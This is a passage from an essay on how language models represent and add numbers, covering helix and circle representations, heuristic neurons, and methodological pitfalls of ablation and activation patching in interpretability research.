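The two numbers are on separate helices, and the model has to combine them. According to Kantamneni and Tegmark, GPT-J does this at the last position, the equals sign. In their patching tests, a nine-term helix for the sum a + b described the state there better at some layers than 27 principal components did.

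Kantamneni and Tegmark then traced which parts of GPT-J build this helix. The model has 448 attention heads, which move information separately, and 20 of them account for 84 percent of the heads' combined effect. Eleven of these mostly copy the helices for a and b to the last position, five pass the helix for a + b on to the logits, and four do some of each. MLP layers 14 to 18 appear to build the helix for a + b, and layers 19 to 27 appear to turn it into an answer. The model got 80 percent of the prompts right when all but about 1 percent of the neurons were held at their average values. The researchers wrote a formula for the input to each of the remaining neurons, using waves in a, b and a + b with the same four periods as the helix. With the formulas in place of their real inputs, these neurons performed about 75 percent as well.

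This account does not yet explain how the model combines two helices into one. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the model uses the angle-sum identities, as in the clock algorithm, but they could not isolate that computation. This is the most important gap for the criterion of exploited similarity, because the model would use the relations between positions on a circle at this step. If the model instead looked up the answer from pairs of positions, the same helices could appear before and after the step.

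GPT-J's mistakes are some indirect evidence that it uses the circles. When it gives a wrong number, the answer is 10 too low in 45.7 percent of cases and 10 too high in 27.9 percent. These answers have the same position as the correct answer on the circles of period 2, 5 and 10, and differ from it only on the line and the circle of period 100. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that answers 10 too low were no more common when the last digits required a carry, which is evidence against the alternative explanation that the model forgets to carry a ten.

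Ablating some neurons by setting them to their average values raised the right answer's average logit across prompts but did not raise accuracy. Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that the ablation greatly raised the logit on some prompts and not on others. They did not investigate further and used accuracy for that part of the work, but their main patching results still rely on logits.

The evidence is weaker in Llama3.1-8B. A helix describes the model's input numbers well, but the helix for a + b fits its state at the last position considerably worse than in the other two models. Kantamneni and Tegmark think that language models probably combine several algorithms, and that Llama's more complex MLP layers probably favour some that GPT-J lacks.

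A more recent model depends on the circles even less. Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Readout*, studied the multimodal model Gemma4-12B-it. Without assuming any shape, they searched the state just before the answer for 22 directions along which swapping values between two prompts would swap the answers. They then ranked these directions by how closely they aligned with Fourier components. Swapping values along the top eleven achieved only 23 percent of the effect of the full set, and swapping along the other eleven achieved 7 percent. Most of the effect appeared only when they swapped along all 22 together.

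In Llama3.1-8B, the top eleven of sixteen directions achieved 84 percent, but they aligned poorly with the Fourier components. Their average overlap, measured as a squared cosine, was 13.1 percent, compared with 2.6 percent in Gemma. The circles alone therefore do not account for the 84 percent. Juan and colleagues conclude that Fourier geometry is "a signature, not a causal basis". Gemma also writes its answers one digit at a time, and Kantamneni and Tegmark had expected models that split numbers into digits to need additional algorithms.

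### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, reached a different conclusion about some of the same models. They examined GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two versions of Llama 3, and argued that these models combine many rough rules, which they call a bag of heuristics, rather than following a general algorithm or memorizing individual sums.

"Arithmetic Without Algorithms" patched individual neurons and found that about 200 per layer, or 1.5 percent, were enough in the middle and late layers to account for most of the model's arithmetic accuracy. Many of these neurons respond to a simple pattern. One in Llama3-8B is active when the answer to a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of numbers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even. For 226 − 68, several such neurons each raise the logit for 158 a little,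 and together they make it the highest.

Nikankin and colleagues defined a set of rule types and counted a neuron as following a rule if the prompts that activated it overlapped sufficiently with those the rule covers. This classified 91 percent of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation. When they set all the neurons of one type to zero, accuracy on the prompts that the rule covers fell by an average of 29 points, from 95 percent, and it fell less on other prompts. In a second test, they chose the neurons to remove separately for each prompt. Removing neurons whose rules applied to the prompt did much more harm than removing the same number whose rules did not. This is a better control than random deletion because both groups came from the important neurons. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) notes that ablating arithmetic neurons leaves many other abilities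 comparatively unaffected.

This account challenges the claim that the models exploit a structural similarity. A neuron that is active for even numbers is useful because its activity correlates with evenness, so it is a detector. If a model were only a large collection of detectors, arranging its states on a helix might not contribute to its success.

The two accounts overlap. Nikankin and colleagues call Fourier features "only a partial view" and say that some heuristics rely on them. The period-2 component of the helix separates even numbers from odd ones, and the linear term gives a number's approximate size. A rule about evenness or a range of values could therefore describe what one neuron reads from the helix.

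*Arithmetic in the Wild* gives the best evidence that rules of this kind can be part of a circular computation. In layer 18 of Llama3.1-8B, it identifies 28 neurons, 0.2 percent of the layer, whose activity repeats with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 as the sum increases. Setting these neurons to zero reduced accuracy on addition from 95 to 24 percent. Setting all the layer's other neurons to zero instead reduced accuracy only to 86 percent. The additional errors in the second test were mostly on sums with two large inputs, so the selection probably missed some neurons with long periods.

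Neurons with the same period write to the same circle. Each pushes the state in a fixed direction by an amount that depends on the inputs, and the pushes add up to an arrow pointing to the sum's place on the circle. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, the interpretability company's own account of this work, illustrates the result with 6 + 8. The circle of period 2 gives 0, and those of periods 5 and 10 both give 4, which are the correct values for 14. One of the two neurons with period 2 looks like a heuristic on its own, because it responds when an even and an odd number add up to an odd one. Removing both neurons shifted probability from the right answer to its neighbours, which have the wrong parity, so the pair refines an estimate that the other circles also support.

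In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) describe the same kind of computation in terms of digits. They found groups of neurons for units, tens and hundreds in several models. In one example, they ran a model on 347 + 231 (= 578) but replaced the units group's activations with those from 261 + 512 (= 773), and the model answered 573. In Llama 3 8B, such swaps produced exactly the intended answer in 51 percent of additions for the units, 33 percent for the tens and 68.5 percent for the hundreds. This is compatible with circles, because changing a number by 10 does not move it on the circles of periods 2, 5 and 10. But Baeumel and colleagues did not test the circles, their main experiments excluded sums with carries, and the groups together included about 60 percent of the MLP neurons in an average layer.

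Ablation cannot easily distinguish a bag of heuristics from a clock. Removing the important neurons should cause errors in either case, and so should removing the helix, because the heuristics may read from it. The difference is that a clock uses the order of the numbers around each circle, while the heuristics use only the fact that different remainders have different positions.

### The helix experiments and the five requirements

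GPT-J meets requirement 1 more convincingly than most of the small networks. Removing the helix at an input number changes the state before many later layers use it, and harms addition about as much as removing the whole state. The interventions on Fourier-aligned directions in Gemma give much less reason to think that its success depends on circles.

The best evidence on requirement 2 comes from embeddings. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* reports that moving imprecise embeddings closer to a model's own pattern of waves improved its arithmetic. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski require a graded effect, and few experiments test whether increasing similarity improves performance. The ranking of polynomial, circles and helix in the patching test is not a comparable scale of similarity, because those fits also differ in how much information about each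 number they contain.

The replacement result largely meets requirement 3. The helix does better on addition than principal components that reproduce the real state at least as closely, so neither general damage nor closeness to the real state explains its effect. Zhou and colleagues' two filters produced different errors, which supports the same conclusion. The removal result still needs a control that deletes equally large differences between numbers.

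Patching also shows that the model's answer follows the number that the helix encodes. This is evidence about what the model does, but requirement 4 concerns whether it succeeds. Every addition test judged answers by ordinary addition, so the match between helix and target changed only when the helix did. The other tasks change the target while GPT-J's state stays the same, but a weaker result on them may only mean that the model uses other information, so it does not show that a poorer match caused more mistakes.

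Requirement 5 remains unmet. Deleting the helix probably leaves the 100 numbers distinct in the remaining directions, but it removes their differences from the part of the state that the model uses for addition. Replacement puts each number close to its usual position, so a model that treated those positions as entries in a list would also respond correctly. Replacement also works for numbers left out of the fit, which shows that the positions follow a regular pattern but not that later layers use it. The neurons in Llama's layer 18 give some reason to think that later layers do, since their outputs combine as arrows on a circle. To confirm this, an experimenter would have to change the order of the numbers on that circle while keeping them equally far apart.

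## Breaking or shifting the structure while keeping numbers distinguishable

Deleting a circle removes both the arrangement of the numbers and the information about which number is present, so it harms a set of detectors as much as a map. Suppose a machine has seven states, one for each number, and uses them only to look up answers in a table. The states might be seven colours in no particular order. Painting them all grey would make the machine fail, even though the relations among the colours never mattered.

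Frequency ablation is also a poor way to disturb one chosen relation. Riemenschneider and Frank note that a frequency is a pattern across all the numbers. Removing a frequency therefore moves every number. Swapping two numbers also changes the waves at every frequency, so an experimenter who wants to alter only the order of 1 and 2 has to move the numbers themselves.

### An illustrative clock with seven numbers

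The next example is a calculation and does not describe a trained network. It uses the clock algorithm, which Zhong and colleagues describe in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) as adding the angles of two points on a circle. With p = 7 and a single circle of frequency 1, the circle has seven evenly spaced places, and the number n is normally at place n. The read-out adds the places of the two inputs, modulo 7, and outputs the number normally at the resulting place. The experimenter moves the points, using the same altered circle for both inputs, and leaves the read-out unchanged.

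Let e(n) be the number of places n has moved forward. The answer to a + b is then off by e(a) + e(b), so it is right only when e(a) + e(b) is a multiple of 7. This rule gives all the scores in the table except the one for moving the points to the centre. The similarity column uses the earlier measure based on phase error at frequency 1, which rotating the whole circle does not change. The loss assumes each logit is a cosine of height 1.

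| Change to the circle | Similarity | Sums correct, of 49 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 49 | 1.18 |
| All points move to the centre | Undefined | 7 (by guessing) | 1.95 |
| 1 and 2 swap places | 0.84 | 27 | 1.39 |
| 1 moves to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 1 | 0.67 | 16 | 1.67 |
| Every position doubles | 0.02 | 7 | 2.18 |
| Every point moves one step forward | 1 | 0 | 2.40 |
| Every point moves half a turn | 1 | 49 | 1.18 |

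At the centre, all seven numbers have the same state and every logit is zero, so the clock's accuracy is at chance, one in seven. Most experiments perform this deletion.

Swapping 1 and 2 gives e(1) = 1 and e(2) = −1. The 25 sums that use only the other five numbers stay right because those numbers haven't moved. The sums 1 + 2 and 2 + 1 are also right because their two errors cancel, which brings the total to 27. Every other sum is left with an error.

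In the three-way move, e(1) = 1, e(2) = 1 and e(3) = −2. The other four numbers don't move, so the 16 sums that use only those numbers are correct. None of the three errors is a multiple of 7, and no two add up to one, so the other 33 sums are wrong. Unlike the move to the centre, the swap and the three-way move keep the same seven distinct points, so they cause errors only by changing which number is at which point.

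Doubling puts n at place 2n, so e(n) = n and a sum is right only if a + b is a multiple of 7, which holds for 7 of the 49 pairs. For 4 + 5, the inputs sit at places 1 and 3, and the clock gives 4 instead of 2. The answer is always twice what it should be, so all 49 sums come out right if the experimenter relabels the read-out so that place 4 means 2, place 6 means 3 and so on. The doubled circle is the circle of frequency 2, which preserves sums as well as the original does, although 1 is no longer next to 0.

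No such relabelling can correct for the swap. After 1 and 2 change places, 1 + 1 and 0 + 4 both lead to place 4, but the right answers are 2 and 4, and one place cannot stand for both. The clock therefore works only if pairs with the same sum arrive at the same place and pairs with different sums arrive at different places.

Moving every point one step forward keeps all the distances between points but makes every answer 2 too high, because the answer circle has not turned to match. A half turn moves every point as far as possible but leaves every answer unchanged, because the half turns of the two inputs add up to a full turn.

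The similarity score can mislead in these cases, since it is 1 for a circle that gets every sum wrong and 0.02 for one that needs only new labels. An experimenter who uses it has to specify which frequency counts as a match and include the position of the answer circle. Accuracy doesn't distinguish shuffling the seven points at random from moving them all to the centre, because the clock gets 7 of the 49 sums right on average either way. Loss separates some of these cases. It is higher after the doubling or the one-step shift than after deletion, because the clock gives particular wrong answers more probability instead of spreading it evenly.

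A network with several circles would be harder to disturb. If the clock uses all three frequencies available for p = 7, swapping 1 and 2 only on the circle of frequency 1 leaves all 49 sums correct, because the other two circles outweigh it. An experimenter would have to rearrange every circle the network uses, or measure the loss instead of accuracy.

### Why a lookup table gets the same scores

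The example shows what a clock needs, but the scores would not prove that a network is a clock. A network whose read-out is a table with an entry for each pair of states would also score 27, 16, 7 and 0. After the swap, the number 1 produces the state that 2 used to produce, so both the table and the clock give the answer to 2 + 3 when the input is 1 + 3. Moving a number into another number's place is equivalent to giving the network the other number as its input, so any network that adds perfectly will respond in the same way.

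Relabelling the answers does not separate them either, because doubling also makes the table's answers exactly twice what they should be, and the same new labels correct them. Retraining the whole read-out would change the thing being tested, which is the same problem as in the thermostat example.

The clock and the table give different results at positions that no number normally occupies. Suppose the first input moves half a step forward and the second half a step back. The shifts cancel, so the clock still gets all 49 sums right. The table has no entries for these positions. If it used the nearest entry and broke ties at random, each input would count as its own number half the time and as a neighbour the other half. The answer would be right only when both inputs stayed or both moved, which is half the time. A network that had learned a table might respond to in-between positions differently,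 but nothing in its training would have made it respond correctly.

This is a better test of requirement 5 than a permutation. It keeps the numbers distinguishable, and it predicts that the network will succeed after one change and make a specific error after another. For example, if both inputs move half a step forward, the clock's answer should be exactly one too high every time.

### Half a turn in trained networks

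One published intervention happens to use in-between positions. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) studied networks with one hidden layer and a separate embedding for each of the two inputs, including networks for addition modulo 53. They multiplied every value in an embedding by −1, which moves each point on a circle to the opposite side. Because 53 is odd, the new points lie midway between the old ones.

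Negating one input's embedding reduced accuracy to 0 percent, but negating both left it at 99.69 percent. A clock mechanism would produce this pattern because each negation rotates the answer by half a turn, so one negation moves it to the opposite side of the circle and two bring it back.

Many other methods would do the same. The pizza algorithm adds the two points as vectors and then uses twice the angle of the sum. Negating one input rotates the sum by a quarter turn, which doubles to a half turn. Negating both rotates it by a half turn, which doubles to a full turn.

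Even a network without circles could pass because of how its neurons compute. Each hidden neuron adds a value from the first input to a value from the second and replaces a negative total with zero. Negating both inputs changes a total of x to −x, and the neuron's output for −x equals its output for x, minus x. The extra term is the sum of two values, each of which depends on only one input. If these extra terms mostly cancel in the output layer, the answers stay right however the numbers are arranged.

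Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, had already found this pattern in a task with no circle of numbers to rotate. Their networks learned to combine permutations, the 120 ways of reordering five objects. Accuracy was 0 percent after they changed the sign of one embedding and 100 percent after they changed the signs of both. Wu and colleagues warn that interventions of this kind can give the same results for different algorithms. They prefer to test an explanation by whether it can guarantee a network's accuracy with less computation than checking every input.

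Both groups also swapped the two embeddings. Accuracy fell to 3.85 percent for addition modulo 53, where chance is 1.9 percent, and to 1 percent for the permutations. The addition network failed even though the numbers kept their arrangement within each embedding, probably because the next layer has separate weights for each input, and each set of weights now received values in an unfamiliar form.

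No published experiment appears to have permuted the individual number states inside a trained addition network. Activation patching comes closest, because it replaces one number's state with another's, but a model with a lookup table would respond the same way as one that exploits the structure.

*Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense* (2026) offers a useful design from work on vision. It examined trained image networks whose activations carry information about proportion and about how many objects a picture contains. The researchers transformed the activations to change the angle between the directions for these two quantities while roughly preserving how much their representations overlapped, then changed the overlap while roughly preserving the angle. Increasing the overlap made a quantity harder to decode from the activations, and ablating one quantity then did more damage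 to the other. These transformations changed the relation between two sets of states without removing the states. But decoding accuracy measures what an experimenter can read from a network, and an addition experiment would have to measure whether the network still gets the sums right.

### The helix fitted to shuffled numbers

Kantamneni and Tegmark's shuffled-helix control, which had no comparable effect on the answer, randomized the order of the numbers only in the helix formula and left GPT-J's states unchanged. The formula might, for example, have described the state for 23 with the sines and cosines for 61.

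The control is needed because a formula with enough free terms can fit almost anything, and its success would then be weak evidence for a helix. But the helix has only eight terms that vary, and there are 100 numbers. If the order is random, eight terms should capture about 8 percent of the variation among the states. The calculated states therefore all lie close to the average, and inserting one resembles replacing a number's state with the mean.

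The shuffled fit fails because it contains little information about which number is present, so it would fail whether the model adds by rotation or looks up answers from a list. The failure shows that the helix formula is not flexible enough to fit every arrangement, which strengthens the main patching result. It cannot show what would happen if the model's own numbers changed places.

### Setting the phase in Llama

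*Arithmetic in the Wild* moved a model's states around its circles. The experiments gave Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "What month is six months after August?", similar questions about weekdays and hours, and ordinary sums. They moved the states at layer 18, at the last position in the prompt, where the model combines the two inputs.

The researchers first trained probes on ordinary addition. For each period, one probe estimated the sine of the sum's angle and another estimated the cosine, which together gave the sum's position on that circle. Clear circles appeared at periods 2, 5, 10 and 20, and the researchers also used 50 and 100. They then chose a target sum, calculated its angle on each circle and replaced the model's position with the new one, leaving the rest of the state unchanged. For "What month is four months after March?", the sum is 7 and the answer is July. If the researchers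 set the circles to 6, the model should answer June.

When the researchers steered every month question towards each target from 1 to 12 and averaged the model's output probabilities, the intended month stood out. Weekdays, hours and small sums gave similar results. The probes were not trained on questions about months, so this is good evidence that the model uses the same circles for months as for numbers.

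However, the intervention had to be strong. The researchers kept the angle for the target but multiplied the original radius by 10, which pushes the state far outside its usual range. They take the need for such a large factor as a sign that these circles alone may not override the rest of the computation. Results for single prompts were much noisier than the averages. Steering "Seven months after January" worked for most targets, but steering "Three months after January" largely failed.

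The choice of labels made the weekday results harder to interpret. The researchers counted Saturday as 0 because this gave the most consistent steering. When they moved activations between weekday questions and sums, a different numbering, with Monday as 5, fitted best. They say they do not understand how Llama numbers the days. In the seven-number clock, a one-step shift turns a perfect score into zero, so being free to choose the starting point can greatly affect whether steering seems to work.

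Steering by phase comes much closer to meeting requirement 5 than deletion does, because the state still specifies a sum after the change. But every target was a whole number, so later layers could have treated each set of angles as the label for a sum, without using the order of the sums around the circles. Shifting the two inputs half a step in opposite directions would be a more decisive test, and Llama may be suitable for it. Just before the hidden neurons of layer 18, the researchers found separate sets of directions for the starting month and for the number of months to add. Swapping values along these directions between prompts changed the answer as intended in 93.4 and 97.5 percent of cases, compared with 61.7 and 63.8 percent for ordinary addition. If the two month inputs have measurable angles at that point, an experimenter could move one forward and the other back and check whether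 the answer stays the same.

### Circles that Llama does not add with

Llama's circles for months and weekdays match the calendar, but the model does not seem to count forward around them when it adds. *Arithmetic in the Wild* gives several kinds of evidence for this.

The researchers could recover a circle for the starting month or day at that word's position in the prompt, in every part of the model. At the last position, they could not reliably recover a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25, although the answer had started to emerge by layer 18.

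The best evidence comes from patching between tasks. When the researchers moved the relevant part of the state from "six months after August" into an ordinary addition prompt, the model tended to answer 14, because August is the eighth month. Over 60 percent of such patches produced the expected sum or that sum plus 100, and none produced a month. Sums of 3 and 15 both lead to March and would share the same place on a circle of twelve months, but after patching they gave different numbers. Some of the model's mistakes also fit this account. When Llama answered months questions wrongly, patching still produced the correct sum in 63 percent of cases. For "twenty months after October", for example, the model had correctly added to 30 but failed to convert 30 into June.

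Its accuracy also depends on whether the sum goes past the end of the year. The table gives the percentage of correct answers in each case.

| Task | Sum stays within the cycle | Sum goes past the end |
|---|---|---|
| Months | 100 | 55.0 |
| Weekdays | 95.2 | 64.9 |
| Hours | 100 | 60.6 |

Rotation around a circle has no endpoint, so sums that go past the end of the calendar should be no harder for a model that counted around it. These sums are also larger on average, which might explain part of the gap, but the patching results do not depend on this comparison.

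The calendar circles are therefore a clear case of structural similarity that the system does not exploit, even though the similarity seems perfectly suited to the task. Llama could still use the circles for something else, such as producing the name of the month from the circle at the last position or answering other kinds of question with the circle of input months. Researchers have to establish separately for each step of the computation whether a system exploits a similarity.

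*Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) reports a similar mismatch for ordinary numbers. Language models separate numbers with different digit counts, such as 9 and 10. The separation was clearest in layers 16 to 27, but patching there changed the model's confidence by only 0.01 to 0.06. This geometry had a causal role in earlier layers, where it was still forming. An experimenter who patched only the layers with the clearest structure could easily conclude that the model never uses it.

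### Steering along a curve

If later layers respond to the shape of a circle, the path a state takes between two points on it should matter. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, compared two paths in Llama-3.1-8B. They averaged the model's states for each answer, such as each day of the week, and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They then moved the state from one day to another in 50 steps, either along the curve or in a straight line across the inside of the loop.

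The model's probability shifted through the days in order along the curve. Along the straight line, it jumped between non-adjacent days, and unrelated words sometimes became more likely than any day. Wurgaft and colleagues measured how far the outputs strayed from those the model produces without intervention.

| Task | Along the curve | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
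| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

The curve did better than the straight line by a factor of 2.8 on average, but this is limited evidence about order. A curve from Tuesday to Friday passes through the average states for Wednesday and Thursday, so a model with a separate entry for each day would also produce Wednesday and then Thursday. A straight line leaves the region where the model's states normally lie, and unfamiliar inputs can be expected to produce odd outputs.

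A second experiment partly answers this objection. Wurgaft and colleagues started from a smooth sequence of ordinary outputs and searched for activations that would produce it. The paths they found followed the fitted curve fairly closely, even though the search did not use that curve as its goal. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, these paths scored 0.77 for weekdays and 0.75 for months, compared with 0.42 and 0.32 for straight lines. The model's outputs between two days therefore depend on the shape of the path.

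However, these experiments took place at layer 28, ten layers after Llama adds. They concern how the model turns a finished answer into a word, so they are compatible with the finding that it does not add on the calendar circles. They also measure whether outputs look ordinary, not whether they are correct, and a model could move smoothly from Tuesday to Friday on a question whose answer is Sunday. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski's criterion is about success.

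### Steering along a carry direction

Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, tested a graded change in Qwen3-4B as it added three ten-digit numbers. The model writes its answers one digit at a time. Each digit depends on the digits in its own column and on the carry from the columns to the right. In 123 + 392 + 136, the last two columns add up to 151, so they contribute 1.51 to the hundreds column, which rounds down to a carry of 1. Wen and colleagues call the unrounded value, here 1.51, the carry potential.

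They found that the model's errors were usually off by one and clustered where this potential was close to a whole number. A potential of 1.98, for instance, is easy to mistake for one just above 2. The errors fitted a simple explanation in which random noise with a standard deviation of about 0.05 disturbs the potential before the model rounds it down.

To test this by intervention, they took states from a column whose own digits add up to 3, ignoring tens. The correct digit is 4 with a carry of 1 and 5 with a carry of 2. They calculated the direction from the average carry-1 state to the average carry-2 state, and pushed four sample states along it until the model changed its digit.

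| Right digit | Model's digit | Carry potential | Push needed to change the digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 2.36 | about −0.5 |
| 4 | 5 | 1.96 | about −0.1 |
| 5 | 4 | 2.00 | about 0.3 |
| 4 | 4 | 1.62 | about 0.5 |

The two wrong answers changed after smaller pushes than the two right ones, as the noise model predicts, and both changed to the correct answer. This is the kind of evidence needed to meet requirement 2, because the change is continuous and can raise success as well as lower it. Few other experiments on arithmetic provide such evidence.

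The evidence is still slight. It comes from four states on one path, and Wen and colleagues applied the push in the last layer, where only a rescaling step and the output weights follow. Moving a state towards the average state for the digit 5 there raises the logit for 5 almost by construction, as with the edits close to the output in the small networks. The size of the push measures how strongly the model already favours its digit, but it does not follow the true carry potential exactly, since the state at 1.96 was on the side of 5 and the state at 2.00 was on the side of 4.

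Wen and colleagues found that, at this point in the model, the states for the digits 0 and 9 lie far apart, without the kind of continuous path that connects other neighbouring digits, so the structure is also not a circle. The result supports a graded, ordered representation of the carry, but it gives no reason to think that Qwen3-4B picks its digits by rotation.

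## How ablation results can mislead

An ablation is meant to show how a network performs without a certain structure, but performance can also fall because later layers receive unfamiliar input. Requirement 3, that the effect occur through no other causal route, exists mainly because of this problem.

### Zeros, means and borrowed values

How unfamiliar the input becomes depends on what replaces the removed activations. Zero is the simplest choice, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral state. Suppose a neuron's activation varies between 5 and 6. Setting it to zero removes the variation, which carries information about the input, and also a constant of about 5 that later layers may need. Setting it to its mean of 5.5 removes only the variation. Partly for this reason, *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*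 (2024) prefers mean ablation and resample ablation, which inserts the activation from another input. In *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024), preserving a model's performance under zero ablation required keeping more of its components. This would happen if zeroing irrelevant components disturbed the relevant ones.

Replacing a neuron's activation with its mean can do more damage than setting it to zero. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) compared the two methods in image classifiers and found that zeroing did significantly less damage. This may be because many neurons in such networks are often at zero anyway.

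When numbers are arranged on a circle, their mean is the centre, where there is no number. Resample ablation avoids the centre by inserting activations from another input, and *The Hydra Effect* (2023) calls it probably the most principled method because every inserted activation occurs naturally. However, the combination of inserted and original activations may not occur naturally. With a prime modulus, a number's position on one circle determines its position on all the others. If an experimenter takes the state for 71 and changes only its frequency 14 position to that of 55, the combined state matches no number. Resampling the whole state avoids this mismatch, but it amounts to giving the network a different number.

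Every way of ablating a single circle therefore puts the network in an unfamiliar state, and an experimenter should check whether the result holds under another method. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) adds a useful method, which replaces a component with the constant that gives the ablated model the lowest loss, as *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) explains. Any remaining damage cannot come from a bad choice of constant. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) notes that results also depend on the measure of success and the reference set of inputs, which researchers often leave implicit.

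### Hidden pathways

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves that a common kind of patching sometimes unavoidably produces unnatural states. Suppose the natural states fill a disc of radius 1 centred at the origin. Combining the horizontal coordinate of a state at (1, 0) with the vertical coordinate of a state at (0, 1) gives a patched state at (1, 1), outside the disc. The same thing happens when numbers lie on a circle and an experimenter patches the cosine without the sine. The paper also reports tests of three popular methods on real networks, each of which moved the states away from their natural distribution.

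They think some of these shifts are harmless. If later layers are insensitive to the direction of the shift, their output stays the same. The harmful shifts activate a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on all natural inputs of the relevant kind.

In their example, a state with four entries feeds three neurons, whose outputs add up to a score. A positive score means class A. The natural states for class A are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and those for class B are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). To turn B into A, the experimenter adds the class A average minus the class B average, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Both B states then get positive scores, as they would if the network used this difference to tell the classes apart. But the first B state gets its score entirely from the third neuron, which outputs zero for all four natural states. Moving the patched state back among the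 natural A states returns that neuron's output, and the score, to zero.

The example also shows that averaging states can mislead. The average of the two A states, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), scores zero, so the network would not classify it as A.

Grant and colleagues recommend reporting how far an intervention moves the states in directions that affect later layers, and repeating the intervention in other contexts. A shift with no visible effect in one context can change the answer in another. In a small synthetic task, they chose the directions to patch by how close the patched states stayed to natural ones, instead of by whether the patch produced the intended answer. This reduced the measured divergence from 0.032 to 0.007, and the interventions still produced the intended answer more than 99 percent of the time. They concede that they have no general method for identifying harmful divergence.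 The phase steering in Llama particularly needs the recommended checks because it used ten times the original radius.

### Losses worse than chance

Some of the ablations by Nanda and colleagues raised the loss well above 4.73, the loss from uniform guessing modulo 113. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) found the same effect in networks that learn to combine permutations. Deleting the main structure from one network's logits raised its loss to 7.60, compared with 4.79 for uniform guessing among the 120 permutations of five objects. In transformers trained on the 720 permutations of six objects, a similar deletion gave an average loss of 291.67, compared with 6.58 for uniform guessing.

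Missing information alone cannot explain a loss above chance, because a network with no information about the answer could still give every answer equal probability. A loss above chance means that the network puts too much probability on wrong answers. When the ablation edits the logits, the cause can be ordinary random variation among them. This variation does little harm in an intact network, where the right answer's logit is far above the others, but it decides the answer once an ablation removes that lead. Random variation with a standard deviation of 1 would be enough to raise the loss from the chance level of 4.73 to about 5.2, close to the 5.27 that Nanda and colleagues found when they deleted the main directions from the neurons.

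The size of the excess loss is therefore a poor measure of how much the network depended on the structure. An experimenter can check this by multiplying the remaining logits by a common factor and finding the factor that gives the lowest loss. If that factor is zero, no rescaling of those logits does better than a uniform guess, and the excess came from misplaced confidence.

A loss above chance is a warning sign if the account of the network predicts a loss at chance, but some interventions should produce a loss above chance. In the seven-number clock with three frequencies, moving one input to the centre of every circle gives a loss of 1.95, which is chance. Replacing that input with a random number gives 3.17, because the clock adds the wrong number and gives the wrong answer a high probability. When Stander and colleagues changed the sign of one embedding, the loss rose to about 22, and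 their account of the network had predicted the failure.

### Compensation

Ablation can put a network in an unnatural state, which can make the ablated structure look more important than it is. Compensation can make the structure look less important than it is, because other parts of the network may already supply the same information or may start to supply it after the ablation. *The Hydra Effect* calls the latter self-repair.

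Suppose one layer normally gives the right answer a lead of 15 and a later layer adds nothing. If the later layer adds 12 when the first is ablated, the lead falls by only 3. An experimenter might conclude that the first layer hardly matters, although it normally produces the entire lead.

Other backups operate all the time. McCracken and colleagues found that later layers in deep addition networks repeat some of the first layer's computation, and they compare this to an error-correcting code. They also deleted neurons one group at a time in a network that adds modulo 91. Two groups had only four neurons each, and deleting either group entirely had little effect on accuracy.

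When parts compensate for each other, removing each one alone often has a small effect, but removing them together has a large one. Rangamani's frequencies behaved this way, as did the two kinds of layer that Zhou and colleagues filtered in GPT-2. To detect self-repair, an experimenter can compare the later layers' outputs before and after the ablation, then repeat the ablation while holding those outputs at their original values. In the example, the repeated ablation would reveal the full drop of 15.

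Woodward's condition (M) supports testing a network with its backups held fixed, because the condition requires an effect only in some background circumstances, and these can include fixed backups. A small effect in the ordinary network therefore does not show that requirement 1 fails. But holding later layers fixed can create another unnatural combination of activations, so this test needs the same controls as any other ablation.

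### Dormant pathways

Patching can also succeed for the wrong reason. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed that changing a network's state along one direction can produce the intended output even if the network does not normally use that direction.

Their simplest example is a network that copies its input, x. Its three hidden units have the values x, 0 and x, and its output is

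0 × (first unit) + 2 × (second unit) + 1 × (third unit) = x.

The first unit is disconnected, because it varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second is dormant, because it could affect the output but is always zero. The third carries the signal.

Patching the third unit from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1 changes the hidden state from (1, 0, 1) to (1, 0, 5), and the output becomes 5. Replacing only the first unit, or only the second, leaves the output at 1. But patching along the direction that points equally along the first two units also changes the output to 5. The runs differ by 4 in the first unit and do not differ in the second, so matching them along this direction adds 2 to each unit. The state becomes (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The output changes because the patch uses the difference in the disconnected first unit to change the dormant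 second unit, which affects the output.

Deleting this direction by setting the state's position along it to zero would not expose the problem, because the output would be 0 for every input. The direction would therefore look both necessary and sufficient, even though the unmodified network sends its signal through the third unit.

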